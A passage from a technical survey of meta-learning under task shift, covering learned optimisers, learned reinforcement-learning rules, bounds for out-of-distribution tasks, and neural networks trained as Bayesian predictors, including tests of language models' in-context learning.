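VeLO's inputs help explain this pattern. It receives gradients, averages of past gradients, the weights, the current error and the fraction of the run completed, but not the data the model is trained on. These inputs can be ordinary even when the type of model is unfamiliar, such as one that reconstructs scenes instead of classifying photographs, and they can be unusual when a familiar type of model is very large. In one language model with 100 million weights, the signals inside the network grew without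 limit until many runs broke down, and Metz and colleagues had to add a correction by hand.

VeLO also depends on the fraction of the run completed, so, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, the user must set the total number of steps before it starts. The error then drops sharply at the end of the run. If the user later wants to continue, the optimiser is in a state that never occurred in meta-training. Metz and colleagues tried several ways of continuing on 620 tasks, and simply carrying on gave the worst final error in 52 percent of them. Restarting VeLO on the partly trained network also goes badly, because every network in meta-training began with random weights. Partly trained networks are therefore outside the support of the task distribution, although they are common in practice.

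### Leaving scale out of what is learned

One way to repair a learned optimiser is to train it on longer runs. *Celo* (2025) meta-trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps and tested on runs of 10,000. Its aggregate score was 1.85, against 0.34 for a small version of VeLO with the same training length. But Celo learned a step-size schedule along with its update rule, and the schedule did not carry over to very large models.

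Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, took the opposite approach and made the learned part do less. The learned rule computes a change for each weight, and a fixed operation rescales the changes to a standard size. A person chooses the step size and a conventional schedule for reducing it. If a huge network makes the learned rule's output 1,000 times too large, the rescaling removes that error.

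They meta-trained this rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, each classifying images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The rule then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task they describe as a million times larger than any in meta-training. They report that it outperformed VeLO and tuned AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. On an image task with 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in meta-training, it reached VeLO's final error in about half the steps.

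Although language modelling is usually described as very different from tasks on tiny pictures, the rescaling gives the training and test tasks much more in common, because the optimiser no longer has to account for the network's size or determine how far to move. Moudgil and colleagues removed by design a difference between tasks that VeLO would have had to learn to handle from examples, much as an analyst adjusts kidney scores for age before pooling them.

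It is harder to tell how much the learned rule contributes, because the full system also orthogonalises its updates and uses AdamW for some weights. Orthogonalisation, which stops a few directions from dominating the update, comes from the hand-designed optimiser Muon. A version without these additions still trained a smaller language model stably, but less well. The full system is competitive with Muon, which has no learned part. The tests also included a search over seven step sizes for each task, whereas VeLO ran in its default mode without tuning.

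*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) gives another example of the model-selection problem. In this method, meta-training sometimes resumes a partly finished run instead of starting a new one, and the experimenters chose how often. Infrequent resuming worked best on a small image task meant as an intermediate check, but resuming more often was better on a language model of 124 million weights. The setting chosen on the small task would therefore have been a poor choice for the language model.

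### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a game-playing program learns from rewards. Its update rule determines how it changes after each batch of experience, and a meta-learner can learn that rule too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presents a learned rule meant to replace those that researchers had found by hand over many years. The rule was trained on simple environments such as grid worlds and carried over to Atari video games.

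Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version in *Nature*. They trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, using a large population of agents that all learned by the same rule. They then kept the rule fixed and used it to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its training. They trained a second rule, Disco103, on those collections as well as the Atari games. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which had been used in training. According to the project page, the results rivalled or beat the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and the rule improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

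The inputs again help explain this transfer. The rule receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for the agent to learn. The images go to the agent's own network, which learns each game from scratch. A dungeon and a race track look nothing alike, but both produce a sequence of actions and rewards. The new agent also gets millions of steps of experience in its game, compared with the 25 photographs in a five-way, five-shot task, so the rule doesn't have to supply knowledge of the game.

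A form of the class-or-task question also applies to Disco103, which trained on 103 games from three collections. Games within a collection share a screen format, a style of control and often a way of keeping score. The number of games is a fair measure of the evidence for a claim about another Atari-like game, but the evidence for a claim about a new kind of environment comes from three training collections and three test environments, and researchers chose all six for their own reasons.

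Two small studies from 2026 tested Disco103 under other conditions. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied all the rewards in a simple ball-catching game by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Across the whole range, Disco103 achieved at least 80 percent of the possible improvement over random play. When Luo repeatedly erased its internal memory of the agent's past learning, Disco103 reached that level only for factors from 1 to 1,000. Disco103 evidently used this memory to adjust to unusually small rewards. In a longer version of the game, the memory extended the range by only a factor of ten.

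Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed method from the 2010s, by training small agents on six standard tasks, including four Atari games from Disco103's training set. DQN scored higher on four of the six tasks. On Breakout, one of the Atari games, agents averaged 1.55 points when trained with Disco103, 9.18 with DQN, and 1.42 with a random, untrained rule.

A game in the training set can still be an outlying task, because for an update rule the task includes the agent and its training budget as well as the game. Gaspard's agents had small networks, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, whereas Disco103's rule was learned on large agents that read images and trained for much longer. The comparison used five agents per game and a single learning rate for the rule, so a better learning rate might narrow the gap.

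Gaspard's main experiment tested a new rule on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. The rule was trained on 16 artificial games, each generated by random neural networks and screened to check that an agent could learn from it. Four more games, drawn at random from those that had passed the same screening, were held out for testing. On these, the rule's performance was 96 percent of the way from random play to DQN. On the six human-designed tasks, it always performed better than an untrained rule but never as well as DQN.

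The artificial games all lasted 128 steps, had four actions and gave a reward at every step. In Acrobot, one of the human-designed tasks, the agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum, and it loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. One of the five agents trained with Gaspard's rule never learned to do this. The five agents lost an average of 227 points per attempt, against 82 for DQN.

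A designer can keep a learned rule close to one that already works on a wide range of tasks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways of finding new rules, including asking a language model to propose them. The language model started from PPO, a standard hand-designed rule, and its proposals stayed close to it. They did significantly worse than the other learned rules on tasks like those in training, but better than all of them on tasks of a different kind.

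## Bounds for test tasks from a different distribution, 2010 to 2026

The bounds for i.i.d. tasks give no guarantee for photographs of new classes, or for a learned optimiser that has to train a network far larger than any in its own training. Theorists have extended them to such cases by adding a term for the distance between the training tasks and the test tasks:

average error on test tasks ≤ in-distribution bound + distance penalty.

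In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved an influential bound for ordinary learning, in which a model trains on examples from one source and then labels examples from another. Later work applied the idea to distributions of tasks.

The version for total variation distance takes only a few lines to derive. Let P be the training task distribution, Q the test task distribution, and L(f) the meta-learner's expected loss on task f after it adapts, with losses between 0 and 1. Then

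average loss under Q − average loss under P = Σ L(f) × (Q(f) − P(f)),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Tasks that are rarer under Q than under P add nothing positive to this sum, so dropping them can't lower it. For the other tasks, replacing L(f) with 1 can't lower it either. What remains is the total variation distance between P and Q, so the average loss rises by at most that distance.

The total variation distance is added to the error, whereas the largest density ratio M multiplies it, so which one gives the tighter bound depends on the shift. Suppose a recogniser trained only on Latin letters has an average error of 5 percent, and 5 percent of its new tasks use Georgian letters. M is infinite and gives no useful bound, but the total variation distance is 0.05, so the average error is at most 10 percent. If the test tasks instead all come from one half of the training distribution,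 M is 2 and limits the error to 10 percent, while the total variation distance is 0.5 and limits it only to 55 percent.

### Moving the task means

In the earlier shrinkage example, task means come from N(0, 1) and each task has one observation with noise variance 1. If the test tasks have means from N(s, 1) instead, the two densities cross at s/2, so the total variation distance is the difference between the two distributions' probabilities of a mean above s/2. This equals 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

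Many published bounds use KL divergence, which is often easier to calculate and here equals s²/2. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which gives a penalty of s/2.

We can compare these penalties with a real error by using the rule that halves each observation and counting an estimate as a failure if it differs from the true mean by more than 1.5.

| Shift s | Actual failure rate | Total variation penalty | Resulting limit | KL penalty | Resulting limit |
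|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 0 | 3.4% | 0 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.5 | 53% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.68 | 72% | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | 50% | 0.87 | 90% | 1.5 | none |

Using each observation without pooling fails 13.4 percent of the time, whatever the shift. Pooling therefore still helps at s = 1 but hurts at s = 2, though neither bound is tight enough to show this.

The total variation limit is loose because it must hold for every possible meta-learner, including one that fails on exactly the tasks above s/2. For s = 1, such a system would fail on 31 percent of training tasks and 69 percent of test tasks, a rise of 38 points, which is the most the limit allows. The KL limit is even looser and gives no information when s ≥ 2, partly because it relies on Pinsker's inequality. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead gives a penalty of √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is 0.93 at s = 2 and never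 reaches 1.

### Penalties based on KL divergence

Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, studied a meta-learner that trains in one task environment and works in another, such as a health app moved to a new population of users. For losses between 0 and 1 and training tasks from the old environment only, they limit the expected gap between training loss and test loss to

(1/n) × Σᵢ √((D + Iᵢ)/2) + a within-task term.

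Iᵢ measures how much information the trained system contains about the data of task i, and D is the KL divergence from training datasets to test datasets. With more tasks and more examples per task, Iᵢ and the within-task term should shrink towards zero. The shift penalty, √(D/2), remains even with unlimited data from the old environment.

D compares datasets, and a small dataset gives only partial information about which task it came from. In the Gaussian example with m observations per task, D is s²/2 × m/(m + 1), so the penalty rises from about 0.35s for one observation toward s/2 as m grows.

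The direction of the divergence also makes the size of D a poor guide to how unfamiliar the test tasks are. D is infinite if training produces datasets that could never occur in testing. If a recogniser trains on equal numbers of Latin and Greek tasks and is tested only on Latin ones, the penalty is therefore infinite, even though training included every kind of test task. If it trains only on Latin tasks and is tested on equal numbers of Latin and Georgian ones, D is ln 2 and the penalty is only 0.59.

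When some training tasks come from the new environment, Jose and colleagues give the old tasks a total weight of α and the new ones 1 − α. The penalty shrinks in proportion to α. With 950 old tasks and 50 new ones, setting α to zero removes the penalty but leaves only 50 tasks to learn from.

Liu (2026; first appeared October 2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a similar bound for agents that learn from rewards. Here D compares whole environments. The penalty is √(2D) times the largest possible total reward, so the bound is useless once D reaches 0.5. Liu splits D into parts for the starting state, the environment's responses to actions, and the rewards, which can show what has changed in an environment. The response and reward parts add up over the steps of a task. If the responses differ by a divergence of 0.001 per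 step, the penalty is up to 45 percent of the largest possible total reward for a task of 100 steps and up to 100 percent for one of 500.

Liu notes that these divergences can be unbounded. Changing a fixed reward from 1 to 0.5 makes the reward part infinite. But the learned rule Disco103 handled rewards 1,000 times smaller than usual in Luo's ball-catching game, so an infinite divergence doesn't mean a system will fail.

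For a system that trains on a broad set of tasks and meets only a subset of them later, Liu proves a separate bound that avoids the infinite penalty. It can get worse as training tasks are added, if none of the additions resembles the target tasks. (Liu's bound for supervised tasks divides the information by the total number of examples, as Chen, Shui and Marchand do, and the mint that makes trick coins is a counterexample to it as well.)

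### A single outlying task

All these penalties compare two distributions over tasks. A user with one unusual task wants a guarantee for that task, so Q puts all its probability on a single point. If P is continuous, it gives that point probability zero. The total variation distance is then 1 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, so the bounds allow any error.

In the Gaussian example, a typical task with mean 0 is at distance 1 from N(0, 1), just like a task with mean 5. The distance therefore doesn't measure how unusual a task is.

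Comparing datasets instead of tasks avoids the infinite value, because noise allows different tasks to produce the same data. For a test task with mean θ, the divergence D in Jose and colleagues' bound becomes

½ × [m(1 + θ²) − ln(m + 1)].

With one observation, the penalty is 0.28 for θ = 0 and 0.57 for θ = 1, and it passes 1 at about θ = 1.9. The penalty grows with each added observation, because more data make the task easier to tell apart from the others. With six or more observations, it exceeds 1 even for θ = 0. In practice, though, the extra data help, as they did for the shrinkage estimate at θ = 5.

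Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, also compare data distributions, for MAML with a single adaptation step. If the test task is one of n training tasks with m examples each, the expected excess loss shrinks as 1/(nm). If the task is new, the error also depends on the total variation distance between its data distribution and that of each training task. Their analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks.

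This distance is finite for any single task, but for images it is nearly always close to 1, because distributions such as photographs of lions and photographs of jellyfish hardly overlap. By this measure, every test task in *mini*ImageNet is about as far as possible from the training tasks, and two training tasks with no class in common are just as far apart. Systems still labelled more than three quarters of the queries in the test tasks correctly.

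### Assuming smoothness or shared structure

A useful limit for one task needs an assumption about how performance changes from task to task. The simplest is smoothness, meaning that the expected loss changes by at most K when the task moves by one unit. The loss on a new task can then exceed the average training loss by at most K times its average distance from the training tasks. In the Gaussian example this average distance is 0.80 for a task at θ = 0, 1.17 at θ = 1 and 5.0 at θ = 5, so it does separate typical tasks from outliers. (For two distributions, the corresponding quantity is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Liu suggests it as an alternative to KL divergence.)

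For the rule that halves each observation, K is 0.4. The limit on the failure rate is 35 percent at θ = 0 and 50 percent at θ = 1. There is no limit at θ = 5, where the actual rate is 98 percent.

Someone who didn't know the formula would have to estimate K from the training tasks. At θ = 1, the failure rate rises by only 0.054 per unit. It rises fastest near θ = 3, where the slope is more than seven times as steep. Only about one training task in 700 lies that far out, so the assumption is hardest to check for the tasks where it is needed.

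*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) relies on shared structure instead. It studies unusual inputs to a single task, but a similar argument could apply to tasks. Suppose a recogniser has trained on steady Latin, shaky Latin and steady Georgian handwriting, and the new writer produces shaky Georgian. The recogniser has seen both features, but never together. If the best amounts of image smoothing for the three familiar kinds are 2, 6 and 3, and the effects of shakiness and alphabet multiply, the best amount for the new writer is 3 × (6/2) = 9.

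Netanyahu and colleagues' method makes a prediction for a new input from a training input and the difference between the two. Their theorem requires that such inputs and such differences both occurred in training, and that the true answer is the product of a function of the training input and a function of the difference. The test error is then at most a constant times the training error. That constant is 585 when their coverage ratio takes its smallest possible value, 3, and the other two constants are 1. The theorem doesn't apply if the effects of alphabet and shakiness don't combine as such a product.

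### How little training tasks can reveal about a new one

Upper bounds on error may be loose because the proofs are weak. To find out how much of the error is unavoidable, Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020) proved lower bounds, which no method can beat, in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*.

They consider J possible tasks whose true parameters are at least 2δ apart, while the KL divergence between the data of any two is at most α bits per example. A meta-learner trains on n of the tasks and then gets k examples of another. Its worst-case expected loss is at least

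ψ(δ) × (log₂(J − n) − kα − 1)/log₂ J,

where ψ(δ) is the loss for an estimate that is off by δ.

The number of examples per training task doesn't appear in the bound, because even perfect knowledge of the training tasks only rules those tasks out. The learner must still identify which of the other J − n tasks it faces. With 1,024 possible tasks, 512 of them used for training, α at 0.1 and ten examples of the new task, the loss is at least 70 percent of ψ(δ). Training on 1,000 of the tasks lowers this bound to 26 percent. With 512 training tasks, about 80 examples of the new task would reduce the bound to zero.

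The proof puts the J tasks in random order, so the training tasks and the new task are exchangeable. The difficulty comes from the variety of the tasks and would remain even if their distribution had not changed.

For linear regression with d unknown coefficients, Lucas and colleagues derive a lower bound in which one training example counts for only 2^(−d) of an example from the new task. With ten coefficients, 1,024 training examples count as much as one example from the new task. The bound applies to the worst case over all coefficient vectors up to a fixed length.

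Lucas and colleagues' upper bound is more encouraging, because it uses a method that assumes the tasks' coefficients cluster around a common centre. Under that assumption, unlimited data from the training tasks helps as much as a fixed number of examples from the new task. That number is proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance between tasks, so pooling helps most when tasks are alike and observations are noisy. The two bounds don't match, and Lucas and colleagues suspect that their proof technique makes the lower one too weak when there are many training tasks.

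### Prediction limits without exchangeability

Conformal prediction can give an upper limit for a recogniser's error on a new writer. The analyst lists the errors on comparison writers and takes a value near the 90th percentile. If the new writer is exchangeable with the comparison writers, the error on the new writer is below that value at least 90 percent of the time.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much of the 90 percent can be lost when exchangeability fails. The analyst gives each comparison writer i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses a weighted percentile. The loss of coverage is then at most

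Σ wᵢ × dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the errors and the same distribution after the new writer trades places with writer i. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero. The result needs no assumption about the joint distribution, and it measures only the swaps on which the guarantee depends.

For independent writers, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the two writers' error distributions. Suppose 50 comparison writers are hospital patients with t = 0.02 and 50 are office workers with t = 0.3. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 27 points. Giving the office workers zero weight reduces the maximum fall to 4 points, but the limit is then calculated from half as many writers.

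The analyst must choose the weights in advance, and the distances are usually unknown. For data that drift over time, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink with age. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of standard conformal ranges fell far below the 90 percent target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted ranges stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that fixed weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage if the data are exchangeable.

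The method still guarantees almost nothing for an extreme outlier, because every dᵢ is 1 when the recogniser always does worse on the new writer than on anyone else.

### Training for the worst tasks

Training can also give unusual tasks more weight. Fallah and colleagues mention a "task-robust" form of MAML that minimises the largest loss on any task instead of the average loss. A milder approach minimises the average loss over the fraction of tasks with the highest losses.

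Suppose that 90 percent of training tasks have means of 1 or −1, and the rest have means of 5 or −5. Each task supplies one observation with noise variance 1, and the system learns one factor that multiplies every observation. Without pooling, the factor and the expected squared error are both 1.

| What training minimises | Learned factor | Error at ±1 | Error at ±5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
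| Average over all tasks | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.89 | 0.77 |
| Average over the worst half | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Average over the worst fifth | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Error on the worst task | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Training for the worst half seems worthwhile here because it removes most of the harm to the rare tasks and raises the average error by only 0.03. Training for the worst task loses about 70 percent of the benefit of pooling.

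A fraction of one fifth corresponds to M = 5, meaning that no task is more than five times as common in testing as in training. In the worst case, every test task comes from the fifth with the highest error, so the average error over that fifth is an upper bound for all such shifts. In the example it is 0.93, compared with 1.27 after ordinary training. Training for the worst task covers any mixture of the training tasks, but neither method gives a guarantee for kinds of task that never occurred in training.

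Focusing on the worst tasks also makes training depend on fewer tasks. The worst fifth of 1,000 tasks is 200, and some of those may have high error because of bad luck or bad data. If one writer's letters are illegible, no system can reduce the error on them. When training minimises only the largest error, it then doesn't reward improvement on other writers' letters, because that improvement leaves the largest error unchanged.

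### Falling back to single-task learning

A multitask method can instead protect outliers by letting them leave the pool. Suppose a task has m observations x₁, …, xₘ with noise variance 1, and the other tasks suggest a centre c. One such method chooses the estimate a that minimises

½ × Σ (xⱼ − a)² + λ|a − c|.

Squaring the distance in the last term would give ordinary shrinkage. With the unsquared distance, the estimate is the task's own average moved towards c by at most λ/m, much as in a limited translation estimator. Tasks close to the centre share one estimate, and a distant task's estimate stays close to its own average once the task has enough data.

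If λ is √m, the method moves each task's estimate toward the centre c by at most one standard error, and an outlier's expected squared error is at most twice what it would be without pooling. For tasks from N(0, 1) with one observation each, the average squared error is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the best shrinkage rule and 1.00 without pooling. When the method fits c together with all the tasks, the penalty also limits each outlier's effect on c, so c behaves more like a median than a mean.

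The protection is weakest when a task has few examples, because one standard error is a much larger distance after five observations than after 1,000. A meta-learner is most useful for tasks with about five examples.

### Asking an expert which tasks are similar

When a new task has too few examples to show which training tasks it resembles, an expert may be able to identify them. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, developed a method that uses this feedback to try to prevent negative transfer, where learning from other tasks gives worse results than training on the new task alone.

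Each of their tasks is to predict which patients will develop a particular disease. Every training disease has an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises its estimated causes. The prior for a disease's model is centred on a point that depends on this embedding, so diseases with similar causes start from similar models. Age served the same purpose in the kidney example.

A new disease has no embedding, so the system infers one from an expert's answers to a series of questions of the form "Is disease A more similar to the new disease than disease B is?" It allows for mistakes in the answers and picks the questions that it predicts will be most informative.

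The theory behind the method uses the Gaussian shift again. For losses between 0 and 1, two normal priors with standard deviation σ and centres a distance r apart give expected losses that differ by at most r/(2σ). This is the s/2 from Pinsker's inequality, with s = r/σ. Mäkinen and colleagues use it to bound the difference between the results of the expert-informed prior and those of a prior centred on the average training disease. That difference would be zero if the expert always pointed to the average disease, so a small difference does not show that the advice was good.

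A second theorem deals with negative transfer. Under further assumptions, the expert-informed prior does no worse than a single shared prior if the errors in the expert's answers and in the causal estimates are small compared with the new disease's distance from the training diseases. The theorem does not cover training on the new disease alone, which could still beat both.

Mäkinen and colleagues tested the method on health records from the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. They simulated the medical expert's advice using embeddings computed from a larger dataset that included the new diseases. With one of three kinds of embedding, the simulated advice improved predictions for chronic obstructive lung disease and asthma, the two diseases farthest from the training average.

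The expert's advice made heart attack predictions worse. The score was the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who doesn't. Training on heart attacks alone scored 0.704 and the shared prior scored 0.701, while the three expert-informed versions scored between 0.677 and 0.693. When the system received the reference embeddings directly instead of inferring them from the expert's answers, the scores rose to between 0.705 and 0.714. Most of the harm therefore came from the inference step, but even without it, the best version gained only 0.01 over training on heart attacks alone.

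## Neural networks trained as Bayesian predictors, 2018 to 2026

Mäkinen and colleagues wrote a prior for each new disease and updated it with patients' records. A neural network can learn to do this updating. It trains on sequences from many tasks, predicting the next item at each point. If it minimises the log loss, its best possible predictions are those of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of the training tasks. The network learns this prior from the training sequences, so nobody has to write it as a formula.

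This result is useful when a new sequence comes from the training distribution, but much less so for an outlying task. Bayesian predictions can themselves be poor on such a task, and training does little to make the network produce them there.

### Why the log loss leads to Bayes' rule

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast of 80 percent heads loses 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 1.61 if it lands tails. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) If the true probability of heads is p and the network outputs q, its expected loss is

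−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p. Any other output adds the KL divergence from p to q.

In most tasks p depends on something hidden. Ferenc Huszár's research note *A Research Question* gives an example with two tasks, a coin that lands heads 2/3 of the time and a coin that lands heads 1/3 of the time. Each training sequence comes from one of these coins, and the network receives the flips without a label for the coin. Suppose the coins are equally common, and consider 900 training sequences, 450 from each. About 300 sequences from the first coin start with heads, and about 150 from the second. Of these 450, about 200 from the first coin and 50 from the second continue with another head. After one head, the prediction with the lowest loss is therefore 250/450, or 5/9.

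Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Seeing one head raises the probability that the coin is the first one to 2/3, so the chance of another head is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. During training, the network only had to match how often heads follows heads in its data, without anyone applying the rule.

The same argument works after any opening sequence that can occur in training. Adding up the losses over a whole sequence gives

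expected total loss = entropy of the training sequences + KL divergence from their distribution to the network's.

The entropy doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. The network's prediction then equals the posterior predictive, which is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by how probable each task is given the items so far. Fan states as a theorem that no other predictor has an expected log loss this low.

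This derivation works for any training distribution, exchangeable or not. Exchangeability lets us interpret the network's target as Bayesian learning about a hidden distribution, because, by de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like i.i.d. draws from such a distribution.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out that squared error trains a network to match only the mean of the posterior predictive. Such a network would predict 0 both for a number that is certainly 0 and for one equally likely to be −1 or 1. The paper also notes that even the log loss yields exact Bayesian predictions only with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation.

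### From BRUNO to language models

In 2018 Korshunova and colleagues built a network whose predictions are exchangeable by design. BRUNO converts each image into a list of numbers, using a reversible transformation that it learns in training. It then models each position in the list as a separate exchangeable sequence across images, with variance v and the same covariance ρ between any two images. In the Gaussian version, after n images whose average at that position is z̄, the predicted mean for the next image is

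μ + nρ/(v + (n − 1)ρ) × (z̄ − μ),

where μ is the mean before any images arrive. With v = 2 and ρ = 1, one image moves the prediction halfway from μ to z̄, and ten images move it 10/11 of the way. These are the weights from the earlier shrinkage example, in which task means and noise both had variance 1. BRUNO therefore uses a classical shrinkage rule on features that a network has learned. The weight depends only on the number of images, so the rule pulls an outlying task towards the centre as strongly as any other.

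Neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced the same year, replaced this fixed rule with a learned one. One network turns each adaptation example into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists. Another network uses the average to predict the label of a query. Because of the averaging, the prediction does not depend on the order of the adaptation examples.

In 2019, Ortega and colleagues described the general link between training on a mixture of tasks and Bayesian prediction. A year later, Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks came close to exact Bayesian predictions on small artificial problems. Müller and colleagues proposed prior-data fitted networks in 2022. To build one, a designer writes a program that draws a task at random and generates a dataset from it, then trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a very large number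 of these datasets. A user can then give the trained network a real dataset as input and get predictions without further training.

Also in 2022, Xie and colleagues argued that language models do something similar when they learn from examples in their input. Language models are usually trained with the log loss, so the argument about the posterior predictive applies to them too. But their training data are not exchangeable sequences, because the order of words matters, and often the order of items in a list does too. A language model could therefore be close to the best predictor of ordinary text and still treat the order of exchangeable examples as informative.

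### Testing language models with imaginary patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a test for this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a headache drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company gives a language model these results and has it generate the other 50 one at a time, adding each to the input before asking for the next.

The patients are exchangeable, so patient 51 and patient 100 have the same chance of recovery given the first 50 results. The model's prediction for patient 100, averaged over everything it might generate in between, should therefore equal its prediction for patient 51. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property:

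P(next item = z | data) = P(k-th future item = z | data) for every k.

Suppose the model's predicted recovery rate rises steadily from 60 percent for patient 51 to 70 percent for patient 100. On average, 65 percent of these imaginary patients recover, so the drug looks better than it does from the real results alone, even though the trial has produced no new information. Falck and colleagues call this kind of drift "introspective hallucination".

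They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data from simple, known processes, and found violations in some settings. Short runs of generated data passed the checks, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more examples at the rate expected of Bayesian learning. These models are now several generations old, so someone would have to repeat the tests to find out how current ones behave.

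Falck and colleagues conclude that a model with this drift does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". That seems too strong, because a Bayesian's predictions can also violate the martingale property if she doesn't judge the observations exchangeable. De Finetti's novice marksman improves with practice, for example, so a Bayesian who knows this will give his hundredth shot a higher chance of hitting than his fifty-first. A language model trained on many lists with trends may likewise give some probability to a trend in a list that has none. The violations still show that these models are not Bayesian in the sense that matters for the trial, where the design guarantees that the order of patients is irrelevant.

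### Ignoring order is not enough

A user can reduce the effect of order by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the predictions, as Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) do in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. Ten examples have about 3.6 million orders, so in practice the average covers only a sample of them.

Ye and Namkoong tried to remove order dependence during training. They compared shuffling the training data, adding a penalty for order dependence, and changing the transformer's mask, which determines the items it can use for each prediction. Changing the mask worked best, and greatly improved estimates of a hidden quantity with 41 times fewer parameters.

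Namkoong's group later proved, in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025), that such masks don't guarantee exchangeability. They make each prediction independent of the order of the earlier items, which is a weaker property. For example, suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.9 after one head and 0.5 after one tail. These predictions have the weaker property, because a single earlier flip can't be reordered. But the two flips aren't exchangeable, since heads then tails has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and tails then heads has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The martingale property fails as well, since the chance of heads is 0.5 on the first flip and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on the second.

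Averaging over shuffled inputs doesn't fix this either. Jayasekera and colleagues treat it as a separate condition. Their method adds questions and simulated answers to the input, allowing only questions whose answers leave the average prediction almost unchanged.

In the synthetic tests by Mittal and colleagues, networks with the special masks also did worse than networks with an ordinary mask. This result is hard to reconcile with the gains Ye and Namkoong reported. Both sets of experiments were small and artificial, so it is still unclear which kind of mask is better.

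A network that fails these tests can still predict the next item well, but the failures matter more when estimating how much further data would help. Mittal and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. For both coins, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails. To tell them apart, the network has to generate several flips in a row, feeding each one back into its input. The simulated flips of the trick coin will all match, which shows that one real flip would reveal whether it has two heads or two tails. If the simulated flips drift for no reason, this method gives the wrong answer.

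In July 2026, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, proposed a definition that covers whole simulated sequences. Multiplying a transformer's successive predictions gives a probability for any sequence:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The transformer is "in-context exchangeable" if the joint distribution defined by its own predictions is exchangeable for every sequence length n. Neither exchangeable training data nor a special attention mask is enough to guarantee this. When the condition holds, de Finetti's theorem implies that the network has a well-defined prior over tasks.

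Aswadi and colleagues recovered that prior by simulation. They trained a transformer on flips of coins whose biases were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let it generate long sequences from an empty input, and recorded the share of heads in each. The shares were distributed almost uniformly. When they started it with 32 flips, five of them heads, the shares closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. They did not check whether the network was exchangeable, and say that no practical test yet exists, but in this case they could compare the results with a known answer.

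### A fair coin among biased ones

A network's implied prior may match its training tasks exactly and still exclude a task it is tested on. In Huszár's example, the network trains on coins with heads rates of 2/3 and 1/3, then has to predict the flips of a fair coin. An exact Bayesian predictor that uses this training distribution as its prior is misspecified, because the prior gives a fair coin zero probability.

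Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so the log-odds after any sequence are

(heads − tails) × ln 2.

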